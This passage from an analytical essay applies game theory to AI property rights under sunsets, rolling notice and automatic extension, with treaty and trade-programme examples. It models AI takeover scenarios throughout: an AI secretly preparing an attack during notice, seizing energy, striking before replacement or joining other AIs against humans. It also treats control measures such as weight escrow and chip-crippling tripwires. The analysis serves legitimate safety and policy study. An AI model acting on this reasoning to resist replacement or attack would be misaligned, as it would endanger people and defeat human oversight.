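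Both sides could trust such a draw to be fair, but they would also have to trust the government to obey it. Selten and colleagues raised a related doubt about laboratory games in 1997, arguing that people may not believe the chance of continuing stays constant because they know no experiment can last forever. Dal Bó and Fréchette reply that this argument works only if people are certain that the game cannot reach some particular round. But Dal Bó and Fréchette accept that people may allow for other ways a game could end, such as a computer failure. An AI would similarly have to allow for political interference with the draw.

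If the draw ended the rights while trade was going well, both sides would gain by continuing to trade, so the legislature might grant the rights again the next day. If the AI expected this, it would have even less reason to attack. But the legislature would then be deciding on renewal itself, which would bring back all the problems that the draw was meant to avoid.

Legislators would be more tempted to override a draw that renewed the rights than one that ended them. After a frightening incident, they would be unlikely to keep the rights in force just because of a draw. Salib and Goldstein argue that if people grant AI rights for human safety, overriding them for the same reason has "lower moral stakes". They also argue that existing law is a strong default because changing it takes slow, difficult coordination. This difficulty would protect the draw's result in ordinary times, but probably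 not in an emergency.

The risk of repeal is part of the AI's total risk of losing its rights. If there is a 10 per cent chance each year that the legislature will repeal the rights, spread evenly over the year, the rights must survive the draw at least 84.5 per cent of the time to keep their overall chance of survival at 76 per cent. If the risk of repeal were above 24 per cent a year, no draw could keep the overall chance that high.

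Even a credible lottery might be politically unacceptable. Governments use lotteries to choose jurors and conscripts, mainly to share a burden fairly. Here, a bad draw could close thousands of businesses and perhaps start a war, even though nobody had done anything wrong. A legislator could reasonably ask why the law should create that risk. A permanent grant with the same risk of repeal but no lottery would give both sides more reason to stay peaceful.

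A lottery also defeats one of the main purposes of a sunset, which is to let lawmakers learn from experience before they commit. The draw removes the known expiry date that encourages defection because its result doesn't depend on anything that has happened. For the same reason, it would be just as likely to end a successful grant as a failed one.

The legislature could instead use the draw only to decide when it must review the rights, and then vote on the evidence. But a proper review takes time, and once it begins, both sides know that a vote is coming. To keep them cooperating just before the vote, the chance of renewal must be as high as under a fixed timetable with equally frequent votes. If reviews came every five years on average, the required chance would again be 42 per cent. Choosing the date at random would help only if the vote followed so quickly that neither side had time to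 act first.

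## Does a rolling horizon remove the last period?

Under a rolling horizon, everyone learns which round is the last only when the grantor gives notice. Suppose the law guarantees an AI's rights for five years at a time. Each day without notice extends the guarantee by a day, so the AI can still count on five more years. If the legislature gives notice on 1 March 2035, the rights end on 1 March 2040. Under chance renewal, by contrast, the rights end as soon as a draw goes against them, even if business is unfinished.

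### What the guarantee protects

Under a rolling five-year guarantee, a bank could safely make the AI a five-year loan in any year, whereas under a fixed ten-year grant it could do so only in the first five. But under the rolling guarantee, the bank would always refuse a seven-year loan, unless courts would go on enforcing old contracts after the rights ended. A data centre that took 15 years to recover its cost would need a 15-year guarantee.

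The guarantee also encourages investment. Economists call this kind of contract *evergreen* because it runs until one side gives notice. Guriev and Kvasov (2005), in *Contracting on Time*, compare it with a fixed-term contract in a model with one seller and one buyer. The seller can invest to lower its own costs and make its service more valuable to the buyer, but no court can measure the investment. The buyer has all the bargaining power, so without a contract the buyer would take the whole benefit and the seller wouldn't invest. At some unpredictable moment a better alternative arrives, and the buyer wants to leave. With AI rights, the seller might be an AI and the better alternative a newer model.

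Suppose a nine-month contract signed in January gives the seller the right incentive to invest. By February it protects only eight months of returns, so the seller invests too little. The parties could solve this by continually replacing the contract with a new nine-month one, but only if negotiating cost them nothing. An evergreen contract has the same effect without the negotiations.

The notice period can also be shorter than the fixed term it replaces, because notice has to protect the seller only when the relationship ends, while a fixed term also has to protect it during the relationship. Let *D* be the expected length of the relationship, and let *R* be what an extra unit of investment is worth to the buyer divided by what it saves the seller. If the investment holds its value and the seller is patient, the best fixed term is *D*(1 + *R*) and the best notice period is *DR*. For a relationship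 that lasts ten years on average, with *R* equal to one half, the best fixed term is 15 years and the best notice period is five. With longer notice, the seller would invest too much, because it would profit from improvements that the buyer no longer needed.

If investments lose their value quickly, no notice period is long enough. In this example, that happens once depreciation and discounting together reach 20 per cent a year. Software that an AI wrote for one customer could easily go out of date faster than that.

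Notice periods in business are much shorter than fixed terms. Guriev and Kvasov report that sales contracts for aluminium and petroleum coke usually last 8 to 20 years, while notice periods in both industries run from six months to two years. Fixed-term employment contracts last at least a year, while notice in employment ranges from two weeks to three months. According to *Duration and Term Structure of Trade Agreements*, governments are more likely to choose an evergreen trade agreement if it covers many sectors, and a fixed term if the investments serve trade in a single uniform product. AI economic rights would cover almost anything an AI could sell, which favours a rolling horizon.

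### Why longer notice doesn't prevent an attack

These models assume that a court can hold both sides to the contract until the notice runs out. If either side can launch a decisive attack, giving notice sets a known last round. At one trade a day, five years' notice is the same game as a fixed sunset after 1,825 trades. By backward induction, both sides attack on the day of notice and each gets 1,000.

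Suppose the legislature gives notice after any trade with probability *h*. Notice then brings war at once, as a failed draw does under chance renewal, so the same condition applies. Peace lasts only if *h* is at most 0.00075, which is a 24 per cent chance of notice each year. This limit doesn't depend on the length of the notice period, so a week's notice would keep the peace as well as ten years' notice.

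The trades expected during a five-year notice period are worth nothing if fighting starts on the first day of the countdown. If both sides could rely on those trades, they would be worth 5,475, more than a successful attack would bring, and neither side would gain by attacking before notice, however likely notice was.

### Why a grantor might not give notice

A legislature that has decided to end the rights can give notice and get 1,000 from the mutual attack that follows, or it can attack without warning and get 5,000. It therefore has a reason to withhold the notice it promised. A court could refuse to recognise an early end to the rights, but it couldn't punish a decisive attack.

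An AI that understood this would not be much reassured by having received no notice. It would also do worse if the end came as a surprise, because the victim of a lone attack gets nothing. If it expected a surprise attack instead of notice, the highest annual risk it could tolerate would fall from about 24 to 20 per cent.

The legislature would have more reason to give notice if it trusted the AI to accept the decision. If both sides traded honestly through the five years and then left each other alone, the legislature would get 5,475 from the trades and 3,000 from the peace, or 8,475 in total. If it kept trading in good faith after giving notice and the AI attacked at once, it would get nothing. Giving notice is therefore better than a surprise attack if the AI is more than 59 per cent likely to stay peaceful.

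Longer notice does help here. With only a year's notice, a peaceful ending would be worth 4,095 to the legislature, less than the 5,000 from a surprise attack, so it would never choose to give notice. Giving notice can be the better choice only if the notice period is at least a year and ten months. The minimum might be longer still, since a legislature that wants to end the rights probably values the remaining trade less than it used to.

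Employers face a milder version of this problem. A company that worries about sabotage may cut off an employee's computer access before giving notice, then pay wages for the notice period without letting the employee work. Such precautions suggest that some employers would rather lose the last few weeks of work than risk what an employee might do after a warning, though they don't show how common sabotage is.

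In Guriev and Kvasov's model, too, the parties end the contract as soon as the better alternative arrives, rather than trade through the notice period, and the buyer pays the seller what it would have earned in that time. For an AI with five years' notice, that would be 5,475. Peace afterwards would be worth another 3,000, so the AI would have good reason to accept, provided that it would lose the money by attacking. As with a bond, an independent institution would need to hold the money, because otherwise humans could attack and keep it.

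The AI might also be the one that wants to leave. Salib and Goldstein argue that its need for human labour depends on which resource it is short of. An AI short of computer chips gains by hiring people, who don't need chips to live. An AI short of energy might prefer to seize the power supply, because people use energy too. If chips became plentiful and energy scarce, the AI could lose its reason for peace even if the legislature had not changed its mind. Requiring the AI to give notice would not solve this, because it too would get 1,000 by warning humans and 5,000 by surprising them.

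### Six months' notice of the end of a treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty to give up ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Either party could withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. According to *United States Initiates Withdrawal from Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019), the US gave notice and suspended its obligations on 2 February 2019, accusing Russia of deploying a prohibited missile. Russia denied breaking the treaty and suspended its own participation the same day.

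Both countries began preparing for the treaty's end. President Putin ordered work that day on ground-launched versions of missiles that Russia already fired from ships and aircraft, according to the Arms Control Association's *INF Treaty Suspension Opens the Door to New Missile Pursuits*. The Arms Control Association's *The Post-INF Treaty Crisis* reports that the Pentagon asked Congress for nearly $100 million to develop three missile systems that would exceed the treaty's limits. In March, U.S. officials said they would test a missile. They tested one in August, about two weeks after the treaty ended, according to DW's *US tests first cruise missile after treaty pullout* (2019).

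This looks very much like defection on the day of notice, but the treaty had been failing for years. The US had long accused Russia of cheating, and Congress had approved $48 million for missile research the year before. The notice may therefore have confirmed a breakdown rather than caused one. Neither country attacked the other, and each could still have retaliated against an attack.

The six months had some uses. The US offered to keep the treaty if Russia destroyed the missiles, and members of Congress introduced bills to withhold funding for new American missiles. European governments were dismayed when they first heard of the plan in October 2018 but were ready for it by February.

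In April 1945 the Soviet Union gave Japan notice that it would not extend their neutrality pact, then declared war in August with about eight months of the pact left (ibiblio, *SOVIET-JAPANESE NEUTRALITY AND DENUNCIATION*).

### When trade continues after notice

If neither side can attack decisively, the countdown is much less dangerous, because courts can enforce ordinary contracts until the last day. Guriev and Kvasov note that their contracts work even when everyone knows the end date, because they rely on enforcement rather than the prospect of future dealings. Where courts couldn't help, the AI's customers would at least have years to find other suppliers.

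Britain's departure from the European Union shows how orderly a long countdown can be. Article 50 of the EU Treaty sets a period of two years from notice, which can be extended if the departing state and all the remaining members agree. Britain gave notice in March 2017 and left in January 2020, after several extensions. Until then it kept applying EU law and paying into the budget. The European Medicines Agency had time to move from London to Amsterdam before Britain left. But neither side could have destroyed the other, the courts kept working, and both sides expected to trade afterwards.

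Even where a decisive attack is possible, the two sides might not attack on the day of notice, just as people in experiments usually cooperate until shortly before the end. Suppose both sides keep trading for some time after notice, and a mutual attack then gives each 1,000. The more trade they expect after notice, the less reason they have to attack beforehand.

| Time that peace lasts after notice | Highest tolerable chance of notice each year |
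|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| One year | 31% |
| Two years | 45% |
| Three years | 78% |
| Three years and eight months | Any |

The notice period has to be longer than the peace it is meant to provide, because attacks can start well before the end. In the earlier estimate for the 10,000-trade game, calculating sides start to attack about 1,150 trades before the end if each initially gives the other a 50 per cent chance of being peaceful. Five years' notice would then provide less than two years of peace. If each gives the other only a 10 per cent chance, the dangerous period lasts more than ten years, so with five years' notice it would begin on the day notice is given.

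The results in the table also depend on trust or habit restraining both sides after notice. If each side could predict the day fighting would start, peace would break down in the years before it too.

### How long should the notice be?

The main argument against long notice is that it gives the AI time to prepare an attack in secret. Suppose an AI has a 20 per cent chance of a successful attack on the day of notice, each further year of preparation adds 10 percentage points, and a failed attack leaves it with nothing. If its lapse value is 2,000, an attack becomes worthwhile once its chance of success passes 40 per cent. The longest safe notice is then two years, but the earlier investment example required five. These numbers are invented, but the two aims do conflict, and the conflict gets worse if AI systems become more capable during the countdown. Humans could also use the time to prepare.

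Very short notice has a similar danger. An AI that expected only a month's warning might start preparing long before the legislature had decided anything, because it couldn't protect itself in a month. An AI that expected five years' warning could wait until notice was given. Longer notice might therefore reduce secret preparation before notice is given but increase it afterward.

A legislature could avoid some of this conflict by setting different notice periods for different rights. It might stop an AI from buying more computing power after six months, but let it collect debts and finish existing contracts for five years. Lenders and customers care most about those contracts, while extra computing power would be especially useful to an AI planning an attack. The AI's protection against deliberate destruction should last at least as long as its contracts, since it would otherwise have little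 reason to honour them. But an AI might see a sudden limit on its computing power as the first step in an attack on it.

The law would also have to specify what happens if the AI breaks the rules. If the legislature had to keep the rights in force for five years after a serious crime, few people would support the scheme. But if it could suspend them as soon as it alleged a crime, the guarantee would offer little protection. The INF Treaty had this weakness. It required six months' notice of withdrawal, but a country may suspend a treaty in response to a material breach by the other party, so the US could stop complying as soon as it alleged a breach. For AI rights, the law could require a court to decide whether a breach had occurred before any suspension took effect, but in an emergency people might not wait for the court.

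Letting the legislature withdraw its notice would make the countdown safer, because no round would be certain to be the last. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that Britain had this option under Article 50. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each year that the legislature gives five years' notice, and that it may withdraw the notice at the last moment, which restarts the cycle. An average cycle contains about 5,290 trades, worth 15,870 to each side. If the chance of withdrawal is *p*, honest trade in the last round before expiry is worth 3 + 15,870*p*/(1 − *p*) + 1,000. This reaches 5,000 when *p* is about 20 per cent. With one year's notice, *p* would have to be about 26 per cent, so the length of notice matters again once the legislature can withdraw it.

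A 20 per cent chance of withdrawal may be hard to maintain until the last day, because five years of public debate could show that the legislature wouldn't change its mind.

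## Does automatic extension remove the last period?

Under a rolling horizon, the law contains a countdown that the legislature can start. Automatic extension removes that countdown. For example, the rights might renew every year unless the legislature voted to stop them. A permanent statute works much the same way but sets no yearly date for a vote. Neither sets a last round, although the legislature can still create one by repealing the rights.

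### Who has to act

When a fixed sunset arrives, anyone whose consent is needed for a new law can end the rights by refusing, whereas under automatic extension the same refusal keeps them in force. Suppose a new law needs the consent of several bodies, and each is 70 per cent likely, independently of the others, to want the rights to continue.

| Bodies that must agree | Chance of renewal under a sunset | Chance of survival under automatic extension |
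|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 49% | 91% |
| 3 | 34% | 97% |
| 4 | 24% | 99% |

With three bodies, such as two chambers and a president, making extension the default almost triples the chance that the rights survive, even if nobody's view of them changes. It makes no difference when there is only one body, so automatic extension would offer little protection in a country where one disciplined party controls every vote.

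If decisions come once a year and either side can launch a decisive attack, cooperation needs at least a 78.5 per cent chance that the rights survive each decision. To reach that, each of the three bodies would have to be 92 per cent likely to favour the rights under a yearly sunset, but only 40 per cent likely under automatic extension.

These figures assume that the three bodies decide independently, which they often don't. If they always agreed, the rights would have a 70 per cent chance of surviving under either default. A frightening incident could also turn all three against the rights at once. If it cut each body's chance of supporting them to 20 per cent, the rights would have a 49 per cent chance of surviving the next vote under automatic extension, and less than 1 per cent if a sunset fell at that moment.

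The votes also happen one after another, in public. In the 70 per cent example, the chance of survival is 97 per cent before anyone votes, 91 per cent after one chamber votes for repeal and 70 per cent after both do. Rights that survived this year's vote would last another 37 years on average, so with the schematic payoffs used so far, attacking an honest partner becomes the better choice only if the president's chance of blocking the bill is below about 10 per cent. But if the president had promised to sign the bill, that chance would be close to zero, and both sides would know roughly which round was the last.

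This stability makes a mistake harder to undo. Suppose the rights turn out to be harmful, and each of the three bodies is 70 per cent likely to recognise this. A sunset would end the rights on its date with 97 per cent probability. Under automatic extension, a yearly vote would end them only 34 per cent of the time, and the average wait would be almost three years. That average treats each vote as independent, but a body that refuses once will probably refuse again, so the wait would probably be longer. To keep the rights, AIs and the businesses that profit from them would need to win over only one of the three bodies. In the US Senate, 41 of the 100 members can usually block a bill by refusing to end debate.

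A legislature could make correction easier by letting any one of the three bodies end the rights alone. But the rights would then survive only if all three wanted to keep them, so their chance of surviving would fall back to 34 per cent. The protection comes from requiring several bodies to agree before the rights end, so making the rights easier to end weakens it.

### Popular programmes that lapsed anyway

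American trade preferences show how a sunset can end something that few people want to end. The African Growth and Opportunity Act (AGOA) lets eligible African countries sell many goods in the United States duty-free. Congress passed it in 2000 and extended it for ten years in 2015. It lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress restored it in February 2026, but only until the end of that year. In September, the president signed a further extension to 2028, according to the Sunday Times' *Trump signs two-year Agoa deal* (2026).

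The House of Representatives passed that last extension by 370 votes to 48, as Elimian (2026) reports in *US-Africa trade pact extended*. The vote was on a government funding bill, so it doesn't show exactly how many members supported the trade programme. Still, evidently no large group was trying to end the programme, and it lapsed for four months because Congress couldn't agree on a renewal in time. With automatic extension, it would have continued despite that disagreement.

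The lapse affected thousands of jobs, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US renews trade subsidy pact with African countries* (2026), and hundreds of workers demonstrated in Lesotho, where textiles are the biggest employer. The United States had also imposed new tariffs that year, so we can't attribute all of the damage to the lapse.

The Generalized System of Preferences (GSP), an older programme, provides cleaner evidence. It removed American duties on certain goods from 120 developing countries and territories, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Generalized System of Preferences (GSP)* (2019). It lapsed at the end of 2017, and Congress renewed it retroactively the following spring. Hakobyan (2013), in *GSP Expiration and Declining Exports from Developing Countries*, studied an earlier lapse, in 2011. The study controls for changes in each country's and each product's exports,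 so that a slump in one country or industry isn't mistaken for an effect of the lapse. Exports to the United States fell considerably, even though the government later refunded the duties it had collected.

This finding is especially relevant because trade fell even though the lapse was temporary and the importers eventually got their money back. Presumably they couldn't be sure of that at the time, and some couldn't afford to wait. The programme expired again at the end of 2020, when Congress failed to agree on a renewal. In *Analyzing the Expiration of the United States Generalized System of Preferences*, Fossum, Heiland and Moulin (2024) find that this hurt the exporters who had been eligible.

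If an AI's rights lapsed for four months while legislators argued about something else, its maker could legally delete it before it could collect a refund. A sunset for AI rights would therefore need at least a rule that kept those rights in force until the legislature voted.

A programme can also outlast a particular member's rights, as AGOA has. The president reviews each country's eligibility, and Ethiopia lost its access after war broke out in its Tigray region. According to allAfrica's *U.S. Congress Clears AGOA Extension Through 2028*, the new extension doesn't restore it. If an official could end an individual AI's rights in the same way, each AI would care more about that official's next decision than about the default in the statute.

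Texas has reviewed most of its state agencies on a fixed timetable since the late 1970s, and each agency closes unless the legislature votes to continue it. Most have survived, but a known expiry date lets anyone who can block renewal use that power to bargain. In 2017, amid a dispute over unrelated laws, the regular session ended without the bill that the state's medical board needed to stay in existence, and the governor had to call a special session to save it.

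### Treaties with and without an end date

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 with a 25-year term, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, began a ten-year term in 2011 and could be extended once, by up to five years. The two governments used that extension in 2021, so the treaty had to end in February 2026 unless they negotiated a new agreement.

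The political scientist Barbara Koremenos argues that states choose finite terms when they can't tell how an agreement will divide its benefits. A limited term lets them find out and then renegotiate, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty is one of her examples. A legislature considering AI rights would be in a similar position, and it might want to copy the treaty by setting a fixed first term and removing the expiry date if all went well. The end of the first term would still be dangerous unless renewal looked likely enough. The treaty's members could take that risk because a failure to extend it in 1995 would not have given anyone an immediate reason to attack.

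An indefinite term also doesn't stop members from leaving. Any member may leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, before the treaty's end date. Both treaties depended on their members continuing to find them useful, and the same would be true of AI rights with no end date.

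### When there is nothing left to buy

Salib and Goldstein concede that their scheme fails if humans have nothing to offer that AIs want. AIs might at first buy land or minerals that they could use better than people, but that trade lasts only until the resources have changed hands. If human work is no longer worth paying for after that, trade reaches its last round while the rights are still in force.

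Their reply relies on *comparative advantage*, the ability to do a job while giving up less than someone else would. They imagine a tax lawyer, Alice, who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Her accountant, Betty, takes an hour and charges $300. Alice is faster, but doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost earnings, so she hires Betty.

An AI could have reason to hire people even for work it does better itself. Salib and Goldstein describe an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. It can repair its own computers better than any human, but the repairs would take resources away from the search. It does better to pay people for the repairs, perhaps with a vaccine formula.

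Alice is short of time, but an AI can copy itself and do many jobs at once, so its need for human labour depends on whether it is short of chips or energy. Suppose a repair uses one unit of energy if the AI does it and five if a person does it, including the person's food and heating. An AI short of energy would waste four units by hiring the person, but an AI short of chips would give up almost nothing it values.

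Salib and Goldstein think that more powerful AIs might have more reason to trade. The better an AI is at its main task, the more it loses by doing anything else. A powerful AI that was short of energy might also help build fusion reactors, after which chips could become the scarce resource. Both points seem right, but comparative advantage shows only that some trade is worthwhile. Peace requires the remaining trade to be worth more than an attack.

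A predictable, steady decline in the value of trade works like an expiry date, even if trade never stops. Suppose each daily trade is worth 3 to each side at first, and that value falls by 5 per cent a year. At the start, all future trade is worth about 21,350 to each side, far more than the 5,000 from a successful attack. After about 28 years, the remaining trade is worth less than 5,000. If both sides can predict this decline, they can also predict when attacking will become the better choice, and cooperation unravels from that point back to the start.

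Nobody knows how long human work will stay valuable, and that uncertainty may help. But if AIs keep improving, the risk that human work will soon lose its value is likely to grow over time rather than stay constant, and the expected future of trade will shrink. Salib and Goldstein warn that human advantages could expire in years, whereas earlier economic changes took decades. They hope that AIs would then invest in making people more useful, perhaps by connecting brains to computers, just as American firms train workers abroad. An AI would do this only if it cost less than managing without human work.

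### Striking before the balance changes

One side might attack while trade is still valuable because it expects to be weaker later. Under a fixed sunset, that side is the AI, which is about to lose its property. Automatic extension lets the AI keep accumulating wealth, so humans may become the side that expects to weaken. Removing the date therefore takes away one reason for the AI to attack early, but may strengthen humans' reason to do so.

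Salib and Goldstein draw on the political scientist James Fearon, who explained in 1995 why a declining power might start a war that both sides would prefer to avoid. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a war destroys 20 per cent of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning what is left. Each side can therefore expect 40 per cent from fighting, and both would prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more.

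Now suppose humans expect the AI's chance of winning to rise to 80 per cent. The AI could then expect 64 per cent of the total from a war and would accept nothing less in peace. That would leave humans with at most 36 per cent, but they can expect 40 per cent by attacking today. Their best choice is to attack, even though war destroys a fifth of the total.

The turning point comes when the AI's chance of victory reaches 75 per cent. Its expected gain from war has then risen from 40 to 60, an increase equal to the 20 that peace saves. Another political scientist, Robert Powell, argued in 2006 that many wars happen because power is about to shift quickly by more than the two sides can save by avoiding a fight.

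Trade helps by increasing what there is to share. If future trade added another 20, humans could receive 40 even from an AI that was certain to win a war. But they would receive it only if the AI gave them the whole benefit of peace, and an AI that strong would not need to. If humans expected the AI to offer just enough to prevent them from fighting, any rise in its chance of winning above 50% would make them want to attack now.

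Salib and Goldstein would therefore try to slow the shift. They oppose giving AIs a right to improve themselves, and suggest a legal duty not to self-improve without human oversight. AIs might also have to record how they use their computing power and give regulators copies of their weights. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the AI escape control, since a dangerous improvement might not have harmed anyone yet. One advantage of keeping an AI's rights in force is that an AI with property has something to lose from such penalties.

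Humans could also make a war more destructive for the AI. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if humans were about to lose. In their example, humans can expect a third of all resources by fighting today. If war destroyed a third of resources instead of a fifth, even an AI that was certain to win would get only two-thirds by fighting, so it would have a reason to leave humans the rest. There would then be a peaceful division that both sides preferred to war. But the system would have to stay out of the AI's reach as the AI grew more capable, and an already suspicious AI might see its construction as preparation for an attack.

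### A last round for each model

A particular AI could run out of customers even if AIs in general kept trading with humans. If a newer model did the same work better and for less money, buyers would switch, and the older model would reach its last round without any change in the law.

Salib and Goldstein describe a company that isn't allowed to delete an old model but gives almost all its computers to a better aligned successor, leaving the old one little to run on. A model with economic rights could rent computers elsewhere, but only while it had money. A developer's promise to store its weights wouldn't pay for running them.

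A short working life makes cooperation harder. With the same payoffs as before, peace is worth as much to a model as a successful attack only if the model has more than three and a half years of daily sales ahead of it. Developers have recently replaced their models much faster than that.

Newer systems could probably stop an attack by an obsolete model. The most capable current model is a more serious danger because it can foresee its own replacement, has the best chance of winning now, and has the least to gain from waiting.

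Lasting property rights would make replacement less threatening to a model. If it had bought shares or land, it could live on the income after its customers left, much as people do in retirement. A fixed sunset would end that income when the rights expired, but with automatic extension the model could expect to keep it as long as stronger AIs and humans continued to respect its ownership.

### Would AIs protect property because they might be next?

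Guive Assadi works for Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers. In *The case for AI property rights*, he argues that stronger AIs would respect ownership, including that of humans whose work had lost all value. Those humans could live safely on income from what they owned, and AIs would leave them alone because taking their property would make every other owner feel less secure.

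Assadi compares this with Alaska, where private and state property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take it and would easily win a war if Alaskans resisted. He thinks the main reason they don't is that people elsewhere would wonder who was next and stop working and investing. He also cites Soviet Russia, where industrial output fell by 80 per cent after the Bolsheviks confiscated most land and factories. Russia was fighting a civil war at the time, so confiscation can't account for the whole collapse.

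In the AXRP interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi imagines a society with three kinds of AI, A, B and C, from least to most capable. If B and C took everything from humans, A would see that it might be the next victim. The host, Daniel Filan, objects that the AIs could take only from those who do no useful work, so A would be safe as long as it was useful. Assadi replies that A will one day be useless too, and will want to keep what it has saved.

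As Filan points out, this reply works only if AI progress continues after humans become obsolete. The AIs must also be unsure which generation will be the last. If everyone knew that nothing better than C would ever exist, C would have no future replacement to fear. B could expect C to take its property whatever happened to humans, so B would gain nothing by protecting human property as a precedent. The same reasoning would apply to A. Assadi's argument therefore also has a last-round problem, with generations of AI in place of rounds of trade.

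Filan also suggests AIs might avoid obsolescence through upgrades that wouldn't work on human brains. Assadi asks why humans couldn't be upgraded too, perhaps as digital copies of their minds. That might be possible eventually, but it would have to happen before the AIs decided they no longer needed the precedent.

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, raises a broader objection. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that there will be many competing AIs. One might defeat its rivals, or several might jointly build a successor to pursue their combined goals. Even if many AIs needed property law among themselves, they could leave humans out of it. People don't consider a farmer a thief for taking a hen's eggs, and AIs might likewise not consider one another thieves for taking things from humans.

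The comparison with hens doesn't fully answer Assadi, because a farmer never expects to become a hen, while an AI might expect to become obsolete, as humans had. But Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that AIs could inspect each other's minds. An AI could then check whether another would rob only humans or old AIs too, instead of guessing from how the other had treated humans. Assadi doubts this would work well, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves. He may be right about today's networks, but Yudkowsky and Soares reply that AIs might redesign themselves to be easier to read.

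Their other objection is that human owners couldn't enforce their claims in a world of far more capable AIs. They compare these owners to mice in a city whose laws give the mice most of the property and require the human residents to obey them. Nobody could predict exactly how those laws would collapse, but we would expect the humans to be in charge before long.

Assadi's counterexample is that Amazon doesn't seize the stock of a man who sells ice cream on a beach, though it is vastly more sophisticated than he is. But the seller has police and courts that Amazon can't ignore. If AIs ran those institutions, his safety would depend on whether they still saw a reason to protect him. Assadi accepts that a single AI that could overpower everyone else would have no such reason. He puts the chance of the rapid self-improvement that might produce one at 5 to 10 per cent, a personal estimate based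 on very uncertain data.

His argument is more convincing if different AIs develop gradually and become entangled with human businesses. An AI that owned shares alongside human investors would find it hard to destroy their claims without endangering its own. That danger would be smaller if the law already separated AI property from human property.

An expiry date would separate AIs from human owners by ending property rights for all AIs on the same day and leaving humans' rights untouched. This would give otherwise different AIs a common interest in resisting. Assadi warns that denying AIs rights could unite them against humans, and points out that slave revolts have often led to indiscriminate killing. He also describes how the United States broke its treaties with the Cherokees in the 1830s, which made other tribes less willing to trust its offers. If humans took property from one generation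 of AIs because a date had passed, later generations would have good reason to doubt that ownership protected anyone.
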